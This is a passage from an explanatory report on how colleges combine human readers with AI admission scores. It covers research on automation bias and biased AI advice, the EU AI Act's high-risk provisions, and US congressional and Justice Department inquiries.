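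Professionals can also trust AI recommendations too much. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs each, using AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. This is a problem for colleges that plan to use human readers as a safeguard, because readers may check a more accurate model less carefully.

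People also do not reliably correct a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference, about 90% of the time in the most severe cases. They were not professional recruiters and no job was at stake, so 90% is probably an upper limit, but their tendency to follow biased advice is still worrying.

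Readers who override a machine's score can introduce bias. Kentucky gives judges a risk score for defendants awaiting trial and recommends lenient bail for those at low or moderate risk. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test, and managers who made more exceptions to its recommendations hired employees who left sooner. Keeping employees in service jobs is a much narrower goal than any college has, but both studies suggest that an admissions office should record each time a reader departs from a score, and for which applicant, because otherwise it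 can't tell insight from favouritism.

Experienced admissions officers who have an applicant's full file may be harder to sway. In Lee, Alvero and colleagues' trial, applicants gained only 0.42 percentage points when their officers saw the higher of two scores, a difference that could be chance. If the effect is real, it would still raise an average applicant's chances by about a twelfth at a college that admits one applicant in twenty. Neither that trial nor the New York one shows what happens when an office first introduces a score. An office worried about anchoring can have its readers commit to their own score before they see the machine's. This takes no extra time and keeps the two judgments separate, which a rule like Virginia Tech's depends on.

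### Rules, inquiries and investigators

American colleges have few rules on how to combine human readers with machine scores. The National Association for College Admission Counseling, the profession's main body, added a section on AI to its ethics guide in autumn 2025. Gecker quotes its advice that colleges use AI in keeping with values such as transparency and fairness, which is general enough that almost any admissions office could agree with it and meet it.

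European law is far more specific. The European Union's AI Act classes software that determines access or admission to education as high-risk. Makers of this software will have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs and document how the software works. Universities that use it will have to tell applicants about it and assign trained people to oversee it. These people must be able to overrule the software and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

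The Act exempts some minor uses even in high-risk fields, such as narrow procedural tasks and tools that check a finished human assessment without replacing or influencing it. Georgia Tech's transcript reader would probably qualify if it were in Europe, and a check on outliers might. A second score that changes the total would not qualify, and a ranked queue apparently would not either, because the exemption never covers software that profiles people by automatically evaluating them from their personal data. Most European universities admit students by formula or examination, so the rules may apply to few admissions systems at first. They are still the clearest official attempt to distinguish software that assists human judgment from software that influences it.

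In the United States, Congress is still gathering facts. On 7 September 2026, Tim Walberg, chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study how colleges use AI in admissions and in awarding their own scholarships. He asked how widespread these uses are, how colleges ensure accurate and impartial results, and how they deal with applicants' own use of AI. He also cited reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions or are considering it, but did not name the colleges. A survey with these questions could produce the first national count, which would be useful because colleges have little reason to volunteer the information after what happened at North Carolina.

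In October 2025 the heads of the House and Senate judiciary committees wrote to the College Board about the nonpublic algorithms and enrolment management software that colleges use for admissions and financial aid, according to MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025). They were concerned that colleges might be using these tools to maximise profit or to coordinate prices and admissions. Like applicant rankings, these tools affect the income mix of a class, because students who get too little aid can't enrol.

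The executive branch has narrowed the kind of discrimination it looks for. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) reports that the Justice Department rescinded its rules on disparate impact, the standard under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. That standard could apply to a model that never receives applicants' race but still ranks Black applicants lower. Private plaintiffs can still sue and state law still applies, though in the same month President Trump issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws. For now, a college faces more risk from federal officials if its software seems to help minority applicants than if it seems to hurt them.

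The Justice Department's civil rights division may soon use AI to analyse admissions data, a job it had given to statisticians. Harmeet Dhillon, who had just announced her resignation as the division's head, told a Harvard audience in November 2026 that its staff were exploring this use. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that she did not name the tools or explain how the division would use them. Dhillon had opened more than 100 investigations into universities, dozens of which now send data every quarter. The department has not obtained Harvard's individual records through the suit it filed in February, which a federal judge dismissed on procedural grounds on 2 November.

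An investigator's model would have the same limits as an admissions office's. Federal investigators using a model without the essays and letters could conclude that a college has a racial preference when it has none, or miss one that readers had hidden in their ratings of character.
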